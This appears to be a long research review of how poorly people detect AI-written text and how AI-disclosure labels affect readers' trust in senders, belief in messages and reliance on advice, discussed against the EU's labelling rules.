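Most people are bad at detecting AI text, even when they are looking for it. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings were written by a person or by AI. In the three main experiments they were right 50 to 52% of the time, and neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped much. They took mentions of family and first-person phrasing as signs of a human author, though neither was reliable, and grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, though these were more common in human writing. When the researchers selected AI-written profiles with the features people trusted, participants judged them human 66% of the time, compared with 52% for profiles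 written by people.

Language models have improved greatly since then, but average readers have not become correspondingly better at recognizing their text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only 2 of 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%. That count slightly understates readers' ability, because many of the studies had so few judges that a clear result was unlikely. In one, two raters of application essays were 97% and 99% accurate, but two raters were too few for a clear result. In another study, only 21 women took part, each chatting with a partner who might be an AI. Those who knew of this possibility beforehand were right 85% of the time, and the others 52%.

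*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that 1,054 people couldn't tell AI news from human news. This result deserves little weight because about 98% of the items were AI-written, leaving very few human texts for comparison. The paper also reports at least five judgements per person, which would total at least 5,270, but only 2,318 judgements overall.

The main exception is people who often use AI for writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine hired annotators judged whether non-fiction articles were written by AI. Five of them regularly used AI for writing, and their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles. The other four flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about half of the human ones, while reporting high confidence. Even experienced readers can fail on an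 unfamiliar model. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest model. All the AI articles were wholly generated, so they should be easier to spot than a person's draft with AI edits.

This does not conflict with Zhu and Molnar's finding about heavy users, because Russell's annotators knew their job was to look for AI, while Zhu and Molnar's participants had no reason to think about AI.

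Joos and colleagues provide the best evidence on lightly altered text. After rating the posts, their participants judged whether a human had written each one without AI. They were correct 49.1% of the time, or 56.5% without the "don't know" answers, which the researchers call near chance. But participants flagged 43% of the altered posts as AI and only 22% of the originals, so they could partly tell them apart. Their overall score is low because three of every four posts were altered and people guessed that a human was the author when in doubt. Telling the model not to sound like AI didn't help, since people flagged 45% of those posts and 39% of the ones it had simply refined.

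### What a one-line label could correct

Readers rarely suspect AI help and can't detect it reliably, so they depend on disclosure to learn about it. But a short label may not correct their impressions. A reader who sees an "AI modified" icon above one of Röttger's paragraphs learns only that AI changed something. To judge the writer fairly, she would need to know that the writer is probably less well informed, a little less extreme and perhaps much less confident than the paragraph suggests. The right correction also differs between writers. If she lowered her estimate of every labelled writer's confidence by the average of 8 points, she would still overrate the least confident writers by about 10 points and underrate the most confident by about 5.

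The ratings in Zhu and Molnar suggest that readers think less of the sender overall. Scores on the ten traits, from politeness to intelligence, moved together so closely that they effectively measured a single opinion of the sender. A label that makes people think less of the sender in every respect doesn't correct a distortion that made her seem better informed and more extreme.

A more specific label might do better. "AI wrote this from the author's notes" would at least warn readers of a larger distortion than "AI reworded the author's draft", since the average shift was about 10 points for bullet points and 5 for rewritten paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues warned writers but never told readers about AI, so their results can't show whether such a label would work better. The right test would show people the AI-assisted paragraph with and without a label and compare both sets of ratings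 with those for the writer's own version. A successful label would bring the inflated ratings back towards the original and leave the others unchanged.

### Whether light editing counts as review

An editing rate of 23% is only limited evidence that review under the EU's human-review exception will often be a formality, because a person can read a text carefully and find nothing to change, and Röttger's participants had little at stake in a survey.

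Doctors and nurses behave quite differently. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks in a Dutch-speaking setting, with an AI draft available for each. They started from the draft for 58% of messages and kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that use of drafts in real clinics was low and that nearly all drafts needed editing. It isn't clear how much of the extra editing was due to clinicians' responsibility for what they send, because they could also ignore the draft, and some drafts may have been poor.

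The more serious difficulty is that even genuine review can miss these distortions. Röttger's participants had just written down their opinions in their own words, yet they approved paragraphs that made them look more extreme, even after a warning. The European Commission's minimum for review is a fact check, which would catch a wrong street in a boil-water notice but not an opinion stated more firmly than the writer holds it. A columnist who gives a chatbot her bullet points, checks every claim in the result and publishes it under an editor's responsibility would not have to label it. But in Röttger's experiments, the distortion was about as large when the AI was given bullet points as when it was given only a number.

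## Experiments on trust in senders who disclose AI help

People who learn that AI helped to write a message usually think less of its sender. This AI penalty ranges from more than a point on a seven-point scale for an apology to almost nothing for a work email.

Researchers began measuring how AI help affects trust in a sender more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked Americans to imagine choosing an Airbnb host and to rate how much they trusted each one based on a short profile. Hosts had written all the profiles themselves, including those the researchers attributed to AI. In the first study, 389 people rated the same ten profiles. Some believed that the hosts had written all ten, and others that an AI system had. Average trust was 66.64 out of 100 in both groups.

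The penalty appeared in a second study, in which the researchers said that AI had written some of the profiles but didn't say which. The more strongly participants suspected AI, the less they trusted the host. This could just mean that people call a profile artificial when they already dislike it, so the third study used profiles that earlier raters had judged, 15 that looked AI-written and 15 that looked human. In that study, 208 new participants each rated five of each kind.

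When these participants believed that the hosts had written everything, the AI-looking profiles scored 1.8 points higher than the others. When the researchers labelled the AI-looking profiles "generated profile" and the others "regular profile", the AI-looking ones scored 2.5 points lower. A little over half of the change in the gap came from lower ratings for the "generated" hosts. The rest came from higher ratings for the "regular" hosts, a rise that was not statistically significant but would be expected if the label implied that a human wrote the profile.

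Jakesch and colleagues think the contrast between AI-written and human-written profiles matters, because when all profiles have the same origin, that origin gives people no reason to prefer one host to another. If they are right, the penalty should fade as AI help becomes universal. Later experiments cast doubt on this, because people who saw only one labelled message still rated its sender lower. They may have been comparing it with the messages they normally get, which Zhu and Molnar found they assume are written by humans.

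The penalty also appears outside rental listings. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The participants, who included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, consistently trusted people less for admitting to AI use. The loss of trust was slightly smaller among those with a favourable view of technology. Their summary doesn't give the size of the effect, so the figures below come from other experiments.

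### Partial help against full generation

*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, provides the clearest comparison between AI-assisted and AI-generated text. Each of the 547 participants read one work email or social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. The researchers then told each participant that JT wrote it alone, that JT partly wrote it and used an AI tool to refine and present his thoughts, or that an AI tool wrote it without JT's help or oversight. Participants rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

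Averaged over the email and the post, JT scored 5.56 for writing alone, 5.09 with AI assistance and 4.13 when AI did everything. AI assistance therefore lowered his score by about half a point, a third as much as full generation did. The drop from AI assistance was 0.79 points on social media but a statistically insignificant 0.15 in the work email, while full generation lowered his score by about 1.4 points in both.

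The comparison probably exaggerates how much the AI's share of the words matters. Participants in the full-generation group also learned that JT hadn't overseen the text, and some may have minded that more. Many real senders fall between the two descriptions, such as a manager who types a one-line prompt, reads the result carefully and sends it unchanged. Her penalty could be close to either figure.

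In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 Japanese participants each read four texts, all written by GPT-4o, and rate the supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, highlighted the corresponding sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. The larger the stated share, the more ratings fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability.

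The researchers fitted a straight line to the relationship, which can't show whether readers have a threshold. Participants' comments suggest a soft one. Of 183 comments that described the AI's role as appropriate or merely assistive, 68% were about AI shares below 50%, although only four of the ten non-zero shares were that low. Of 103 comments complaining that the author made too little effort, 75% were about shares of 50% or more. The highlighted sentences were chosen at random, though, and people rarely use AI that way. A writer who lets a chatbot draft the opening, or lightly polish every line, might get a different reaction at the same percentage.

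The wording of a disclosure can produce a similar gradient. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception of News* describes an experiment comparing the labels "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". Participants found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those with either of the other labels. So the town clerk who corrects a chatbot's draft has a reason to avoid the EU's "AI generated" icon even if she is happy to disclose the AI's help. A vague label also carries a risk. Sahebi and colleagues cite a study by Altay and Gilardi in which readers gave lower ratings to headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed that no human had overseen them.

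At least one experiment found no difference between partial and full AI authorship. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), 997 people saw news under a human, AI or joint byline, and neither the AI nor the joint byline significantly changed the article's credibility. On the whole, disclosing partial AI help reduces trust less than disclosing full generation, but how much less depends heavily on the kind of message.

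### Which messages lose the most

Disclosing AI help hurts senders most when the message is personal. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 280 people to imagine organising neighbourhood events with a friend called John, who then sends a message thanking them, apologising, boasting or blaming them. Half the messages ended with the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Participants rated John on eight traits, such as kindness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a warmth score. The table compares these results with those of Sahebi and colleagues, who measured trust. Both studies used seven-point scales.

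| Message | AI's stated part | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology to a friend (warmth) | Some | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Thanks to a friend (warmth) | Some | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Social media post (trust) | Some | 5.59 | 4.80 | −0.79 |
| Work email (trust) | Some | 5.53 | 5.38 | −0.15 |
| Blaming a friend (warmth) | Some | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |
| Boasting to a friend (warmth) | Some | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
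| Social media post (trust) | All | 5.59 | 4.15 | −1.44 |
| Work email (trust) | All | 5.53 | 4.11 | −1.42 |

The changes for the AI-assisted work email, the blame and the boast are not statistically significant. The apology's rating fell about seven times as much as the work email's for a similar degree of AI help. This ratio is rough because warmth and trust are different measures, but the gap is too large for the difference in scales to explain fully. The apology's drop of about 1.3 standard deviations is as large as the penalty Zhu and Molnar found for emails written entirely by ChatGPT.

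Sahebi's figures may also partly reflect credit given to JT for writing unaided, since the comparison group learned that JT had used no AI, whereas Khadpe's comparison group saw no label. Some of Nakano's participants said they admired an author more after hearing that AI had contributed 0% of the text.

The evidence on condolences is only indirect. Khadpe and colleagues cite an earlier study by Liu and others in which people saw the senders of condolences and invitations as less warm if AI had helped. The texts closest to condolences in Nakano's experiment were three letters: one to a friend after a long silence, one expressing gratitude and one encouraging a friend in hospital. Compared with descriptive texts such as an encyclopedia entry, these letters lost about a third of a point more per question on trustworthiness and half a point more on caring and likability, on seven-point scales.

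In Nakano and colleagues' model, perceived competence fell roughly half as much for letter writers as for writers of descriptive texts. They describe this difference as AI boosting perceived competence, but their estimate only compares the two kinds of text.

Even a little AI help seems to weaken an apology. One of Nakano's participants wondered whether any of an apology letter was sincere after learning that AI had written 10% of it. Sahebi and colleagues cite work by Glikson and Asscher in which readers were less willing to forgive a sender who had apologised with AI help.

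Results for news are more mixed. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports a project that the organisation, which helps newsrooms earn trust, ran with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota. Ten newsrooms in the US, Brazil and Switzerland added AI disclosures to real stories and invited readers to take a survey. After reading the disclosure, 42% of respondents said they were less likely to trust the story and 30% said they were more likely to. Journalists had reviewed all the stories, so in the EU the human-review exception would probably have made the labels unnecessary.

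The survey had no comparison group, and respondents chose to take part. Four in five had at least a bachelor's degree, and 30% thought newsrooms should never use AI. Trusting News and Toff therefore ran two randomised experiments on a sample closer to the US public. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents caused a small but significant fall in trust in the news organisation. The fall wasn't significant for drafting or summarising a story, and there was almost none for translation.

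Transcription did more damage than drafting, which is odd because drafting replaces far more of a journalist's writing. These effects were small, and the differences between them could be chance. The summaries and translations also appeared under the names of real news brands, with a link to their AI policies, while the other stories came from an invented organisation. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) note in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* that earlier research had found mostly negative effects on trustworthiness and credibility but provided little evidence on how different uses of AI compare.

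AI editing may even help the sender of a research summary. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with a background in machine learning three versions of a paper's abstract: the original, one edited by a language model and one the model wrote from scratch. The readers rated the edited version best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated one worst. Unlike JT's message, the three versions were worded differently, so better wording could have outweighed any penalty for using AI. Some readers knew which version was which. The others had to guess, and believing that AI had written an abstract still affected their ratings. All 69 had used language models, so they were probably more tolerant of AI writing than most readers.

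The EU's labelling rule covers news but not private letters, so it applies mainly where disclosure does little to reduce trust in the sender. A newsroom that must label an unreviewed summary can expect a small loss of trust. Someone apologising to a friend would lose the most trust by disclosing AI help, but doesn't have to add a label.

### More detail in the label

A longer label might reassure readers who assume the worst about a short one. In the first experiment by Trusting News and Toff, some labels said only that AI had been involved, while others also explained how, said that a human had reviewed the result, and gave the newsroom's reason for using it. Readers' confidence in the organisation rose with each added detail, but it was highest when the story had no label or a label saying that no AI was involved.

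*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) suggests the opposite. Forty people read political and lifestyle news with no disclosure, one line or a detailed statement, and only the detailed statement lowered their trust. About two-thirds still said they preferred detailed disclosures. With so few readers, the result could be due to chance, but another possible reason is that people are more likely to notice longer labels, as Trusting News found. A detailed label may reassure the people who read it but also alert readers who would have missed a short one. The net effect on trust would depend on how many people overlook the short label.

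### Effort, sincerity and legitimacy

Researchers have offered several explanations for the trust penalty that senders face when they disclose AI help, and these explanations lead to different predictions. If readers mind the lack of effort, the penalty should grow with the AI's share of the writing and apply to any text that ought to take work. If readers doubt the sender's sincerity, it should be largest for messages about feelings. Schilke and Reimann favour an explanation based on legitimacy, the sense that someone has behaved as people in that role should. If they are right, the penalty should depend on the norms of the setting and the sender's reason for using AI.

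Khadpe and colleagues tested a version of the sincerity explanation. They asked 119 people to rate, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. Dividing the first rating by the sum of the two gives a score from 0.1 to 0.9, where 0.5 means that the message is no evidence either way about John's warmth. The average was 0.75 for an unlabelled apology and 0.39 for unlabelled blame. With the AI label, both moved to 0.50, although the change for blame was not statistically significant.

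On this view, an AI label makes a message weaker evidence about its sender, so it takes away much of the credit for an apology but should also soften the damage from a boast or an accusation. If people disapproved of AI use in general, John should have seemed colder whatever he wrote. In the main experiment he seemed colder only when he apologised or thanked someone, which is evidence against general disapproval as the cause.

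John's competence rating fell from 4.70 to 4.09 with the label, and the drop didn't differ significantly between the four kinds of message. Asked why John had used AI, people gave 145 reasons, and 73 were that he needed help finding the words. Only 11 mentioned laziness and 9 a lack of regard for the recipient. So in this scenario readers seem to have inferred limited skill with words far more often than a lack of effort.

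The comments in Nakano's study suggest that the reason varies with the type of text, because readers look for care in a letter to a friend in hospital and for checked facts in an equipment manual. In 51 of the 89 negative comments about the letters, participants said that AI had removed the human touch or had no place in such a message. They made those complaints in only 11 of the 83 negative comments about descriptive texts, and in 39 they questioned the author's credibility or expertise.

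Sahebi and colleagues found that perceived authenticity fell along with trust. For the social media post, ratings of whether JT stood by his beliefs dropped from 5.75 to 5.20 with AI assistance and to 4.36 with full AI generation. This fits the sincerity explanation but can't establish it, because the trust scale included ratings of whether JT seemed "sincere" and "honest".

The best evidence that legitimacy matters comes from an experiment on AI-generated news images with 1,171 people (Li and Lu, 2026, *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*). All of the AI images reduced trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, but the organisation's stated motive affected how people reacted. They reacted better when it said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money.

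Legitimacy could also explain why AI assistance barely reduced trust in JT's work email, since many people now regard it as a normal office tool. But this explanation overlaps with the others. Schilke and Reimann say that work looks less legitimate partly because people expect human effort in writing and thinking, so a perceived lack of effort is one cause of lost legitimacy. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* describes the cause more broadly, as a departure from norms that people take for granted.

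At present, doubts about sincerity best explain why senders who disclose AI help seem less warm, and doubts about their skill or checking best explain why they seem less competent. Legitimacy explains why the same disclosure reduces trust more in some settings than in others. A sharper test would describe senders with every combination of time spent working with the AI (an hour or a minute), employer policy (allowed or forbidden), and sincerity (whether the message reflects what they think). If only the time spent affected trust, that would favor the effort explanation over the others.

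### Owning up or getting caught

Schilke and Reimann also compared people who disclosed their AI use with people whose use someone else revealed. Exposure reduced trust the most, and they conclude that it may be better to disclose.

Other experiments have also found that AI use harms credibility more when people learn of it afterwards than when it is disclosed up front. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, an AI byline did no significant harm, but learning afterwards that the publisher had concealed its use of AI lowered the credibility of both the article and its source. *Disclosure Dilemma* (2025) reports a similar result with 1,500 American adults, who saw four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. A "Generated by AI" badge lowered the posts' credibility and the agency's perceived trustworthiness and expertise.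 People who learned of the AI use only after reading found the posts even less credible, but people learned less from posts that carried the badge.

The late group in that experiment heard that the CDC had been "caught", so they were reacting to the concealment as well as the AI. That is realistic, because people usually find out this way. But the extra loss of trust may therefore depend on whether a rule or a promise had led readers to expect disclosure.

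If exposure is worse than disclosure, a self-interested sender still does better by disclosing only when the loss from disclosure is smaller than the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of detection (C < d × P). John's labelled apology was rated 1.08 points less warm than his unlabelled one, which scored 5.83 on a scale that starts at 1. Exposure could therefore lower his rating by at most 4.83 points. Even then, disclosing would be better for him only if the chance of exposure were above 1.08 ÷ 4.83, or about 22%. For JT's AI-assisted work email, the same calculation gives about 3%. Exposure would rarely lower a rating to the bottom of the scale, so the real thresholds are higher.

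These figures leave out conscience and formal penalties, and are calculated as if ratings had a fixed value to the sender. They still explain why the advice to disclose AI help is much more persuasive for a newspaper or a colleague than for a private person. Friends rarely suspect AI use and have no good way to detect it. Schilke and Reimann say that the threat of exposure can motivate people to follow a disclosure policy if an organisation enforces it strictly, for example with AI detectors, but friends don't normally check each other's messages this way.

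### Whether the penalty holds outside experiments

Most of these experiments tell participants about the AI's role and then ask what they think of a fictional sender. Real readers may overlook or forget a label, and may care about it less than they say. Sahebi and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might not behave as they said they would, and their study used only one topic and one fictional sender.

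Readers often overlook disclosures. In the second experiment by Trusting News and Toff, more than 80% of readers noticed a disclosure in the sidebar or at the bottom of the story, but on average only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over it. Even Sahebi's participants, who had just read a plain statement of who wrote the message, misidentified the writer about one time in five when AI had been involved. Most of those who erred thought that a human had written it alone. The researchers had excluded these people from the analysis, but including them hardly changed the results.

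The average effect of a label on all readers should therefore be smaller than the penalty among those who notice it. If 44% notice and the others assume a human author, a loss of 0.79 points becomes an average loss of about 0.35. The experiments are still informative about readers who notice, and a rule such as Article 50, which requires a clear and distinguishable disclosure, is meant to ensure that nearly everyone does.

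A related worry is that participants guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. This is a fair criticism of Nakano's design, in which people rated an author, heard about AI and immediately rated the author again, but it is weaker against Khadpe's and Sahebi's, in which each person saw only one version. Sahebi's participants also didn't seem to know that they were applying a penalty. When asked how a disclosure of AI help would change their view of a text, they gave an average answer of 4.17, slightly on the positive side of neutral, and they rated the importance of disclosing at 5.40 out of 7. If they had been acting on a prejudice against AI that they knew they had, they would probably have predicted the penalty. Sahebi and colleagues call the mismatch between these answers and the penalty the "disclosure paradox".

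Some results suggest that the penalty is not universal. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports that AI help did not change how people perceived casual messages, although it also describes the study by Liu and others in which trust in an email fell as the stated amount of AI help rose. In the Trusting News survey, more than 40% of people who used AI at least weekly said a disclosure made them more likely to trust the story. The people surveyed were readers of real newsrooms, and their reactions were less uniformly negative than those of people judging JT or John.

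The most serious gap in these experiments is the lack of senders whom the reader already knows. Participants judged John from only a few sentences, so it isn't surprising that a label on those sentences changed their opinion so much. If Khadpe and colleagues are right that a label weakens a message as evidence, it should matter less to a friend of twenty years, who has plenty of other evidence. Khadpe and colleagues cite studies that found a penalty over longer exchanges, but an experiment with existing friends or colleagues would be a better test. The results should apply more directly to job applicants, whom readers often know only from their applications. Sahebi and colleagues cite research by Weiss and others in which people saw applicants who had used AI as less competent and less warm, and were less inclined to hire them.

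## Experiments on whether labels change belief and reliance

Readers may trust a sender less without believing the message less, so researchers have begun to measure belief and reliance separately from trust. To measure belief, some ask readers how accurate a text seems, while others record readers' opinions before and after reading to see how much they change. These measures can disagree, because a reader may rate a text as less accurate and still agree with it after reading.

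### Opinions move as far with a label as without

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, asked each of 1,601 Americans about one of four policies before and after showing them a persuasive message on it. The policies concerned climate geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, and some read that a human policy expert had written it. The rest learned nothing about the author.

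Opinions moved by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about 18% of the message's effect. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate the message seemed or whether participants would share it.

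Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they hadn't simply ignored the labels. But 31% of those who saw no label thought that AI had written the message, which makes them a less clean comparison group. When the researchers left out people who disbelieved their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance. Among older participants it was 3.13 points and significant. A small penalty may therefore exist, at least for some readers. The experiment was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about three points or more.

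The word "expert" may also have offset any effect of the AI label, as Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a plain label and found no effect either. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. Opinions moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label in the EU's design. The researchers could rule out any effect larger than 3.7 points. However, at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. An email that a colleague wrote with a chatbot's help is different, because recipients rarely suspect AI.

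A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue and an order to hide its persuasive goal. Opinions in this group moved only 6.3 points, which fits the persuasion knowledge model because the instructions revealed a motive. Participants also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell how much of the resistance came from learning the goal and how much from learning that the campaign had tried to hide it, but a label that only identifies the chatbot as AI reveals neither.

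Some studies have found that AI labels weaken persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. The review also describes a 554-person experiment by Ballot and others in which talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a similar study by Boissin and others that found no such difference. Labels can probably weaken persuasion in some settings, but the loss was too small to detect in two experiments with at least 1,500 people each.

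### Lower ratings for accuracy

Labels have a clearer effect on how accurate a text seems. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a random sample of 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For about half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in learning more. Support for basic income hardly changed (−0.022 points on a five-point scale, not significant).

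The researchers measured support only once, after people had read the article, so this result is not clear evidence that readers doubted the text and agreed with it anyway. If the article changed few minds, the label had little persuasion to undo. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for opinions before and after reading.

The accuracy penalty may also have shrunk since the survey in mid-2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. The label's penalty was 0.16 points smaller among participants who first read a short explanation of the technology. Since the average penalty was 0.163 points, this implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it.

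The penalty for news headlines is similarly small. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true, in versions written by people or by ChatGPT. An AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33. Readers therefore didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". But the AI label lowered ratings about equally for true and false headlines, so it didn't help readers tell them apart, and it also lowered ratings about as much for headlines written by people. Labelling some headlines had no significant effect on ratings of unlabelled ones, which is some evidence against the idea that readers assume unlabelled text was written by people.

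In a second experiment, with 3,003 people in the US and UK, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated". In one version, a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style. In another, AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the third, AI had chosen the topic and written everything. Ratings fell by 0.10 points on a six-point scale when participants saw the label with no definition, and by 0.08 when the definition described full automation. With the other two definitions, the label had no significant effect.

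Readers who see an unexplained label seem to assume that AI did everything. A sentence explaining what the human did might remove the penalty, although a penalty of 0.10 points is too small to justify much effort.

Labels lower ratings of accuracy but rarely change opinions. One likely reason is that readers can weigh the reasons in an argument whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues think the label may not have made their messages less persuasive because the messages relied on facts and logic. A bare headline gives readers much less to weigh, so they have to rely more on its source. A photograph is an extreme case, because it is evidence of an event only if someone was there to take it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' central claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments.

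By this reasoning, a label could do more harm to a boil-water notice than to an essay on basic income, because residents can't test the water and must trust the agency. The harm would also depend on what the notice said. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice more credible when it came from a nurse than from AI, but whether it matched their intuitions mattered more. Since people are used to being told to boil their water, a warning not to boil it, because boiling concentrates nitrates, would start out less credible, and a label could do it more harm.

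### When a label makes false posts more credible

One experiment suggests that a label can do more harm than slightly lowering everyone's ratings. For *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4 turn articles from an official Chinese rumour-debunking site into posts in the style of Weibo, a platform similar to X. Four posts gave correct information about topics such as food safety and heart health, and four repeated the rumours. Each of the 433 participants rated all eight posts for credibility from 1 to 5. Posts appeared at random with or without a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

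| Posts | Effect of the label on credibility |
|---|---|
| Correct | −0.21 |
| False | +0.71 |

When health posts had no label saying that AI had written them, participants rated correct posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones. With the label, they rated false posts 0.09 points higher than correct ones, which was not a significant difference.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made readers think of machines as objective, which made false claims that sounded factual more credible, while correct explanations lost the authority of a human expert. They also note that Chinese attitudes to AI are relatively favourable. But the label raised the credibility of the false food posts even among participants with fairly negative attitudes to AI, by 0.69 points, compared with 1.42 among those with the most favourable.

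Another possibility is that the label made readers less sure of their own judgement, which pulled all the ratings towards the middle. This would produce the same pattern, because the researchers had chosen correct posts that earlier readers found credible and false ones that they didn't. But it wouldn't easily explain why ratings of the false posts moved more than three times as far as ratings of the correct ones.

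The result is tentative because it depends on only eight posts, and because Altay and Gilardi found that a label lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike. The experiments differed in country, type of text and wording of the label, so each result could hold in its own setting. Repeating both experiments in both countries with many more posts would show whether the difference is cultural. If the Chinese result held in Europe, it would be a serious problem for Article 50, which requires labels on public-interest text that nobody has reviewed. The labels would make errors more believable in the texts most likely to contain them.

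### What people learn from a labelled message

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested whether disclosing AI use affects how well people remember public health messages. Participants read the four CDC posts, which covered antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss, and answered two multiple-choice questions after each. The researchers report that people who saw an AI disclosure upfront knew 17% less of the content.

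The paper's statistical model expresses the effect in odds, so that figure corresponds to a 17% fall in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got an average of 6.32 out of eight questions right, or 79%. Reducing the odds by 17% from there gives about 76%, a loss of roughly a quarter of a question. The loss is still real, and the badge probably didn't cause it by distracting people, because a similar badge denying any use of AI had no such effect. Long and colleagues suspect that people read a message less deeply once they know that AI produced it.

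The upfront disclosure also lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale but barely changed the CDC's trustworthiness (−0.01). People who learned only after rating the posts that the CDC had hidden its use of AI rated the agency's trustworthiness 0.51 points lower. This late disclosure could not affect their ratings of the posts. Disclosure can therefore affect belief in a message and trust in its sender differently.

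An agency that issues urgent warnings might reasonably accept the small loss of belief and learning to protect its reputation, because it needs people to believe the next warning too.

### Acting on labelled advice

Few of these measures capture reliance. When the advice is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* defines as

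(second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a homeowner guesses that a repair will cost €800, reads advice that it will cost €1,000 and changes her guess to €900. Her weight of advice is 100/200, or 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

The available figures show no clear difference in how much people relied on AI and human advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated the weight people gave to advice when they revised a forecast at 0.65 for an organisation's AI, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert. The 95% confidence intervals were too wide to rank the sources, at 0.42 to 0.79 for the organisation's AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert.

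A better test of labels is to give everyone identical advice and vary only its stated source. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2022 study of this kind by Vodrahalli and others, which found suggestive evidence that people revise their estimates similarly whether the advice is labeled as human or AI. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Those who believed the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate gave its advice about 0.03 more weight. This is a correlation, but if the belief caused the difference in weight, a label that lowers perceived accuracy by a few points would hardly change reliance.

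In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), participants reported the result of a die roll and could profit by lying. Without advice, they reported an average of 4.22, above the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Advice encouraging dishonesty, written by the early language model GPT-2, raised the average to 4.99 when participants didn't know its source. Disclosing the source made no significant difference. But participants stood to gain from following the advice, and might have been more selective about advice that went against their interests.

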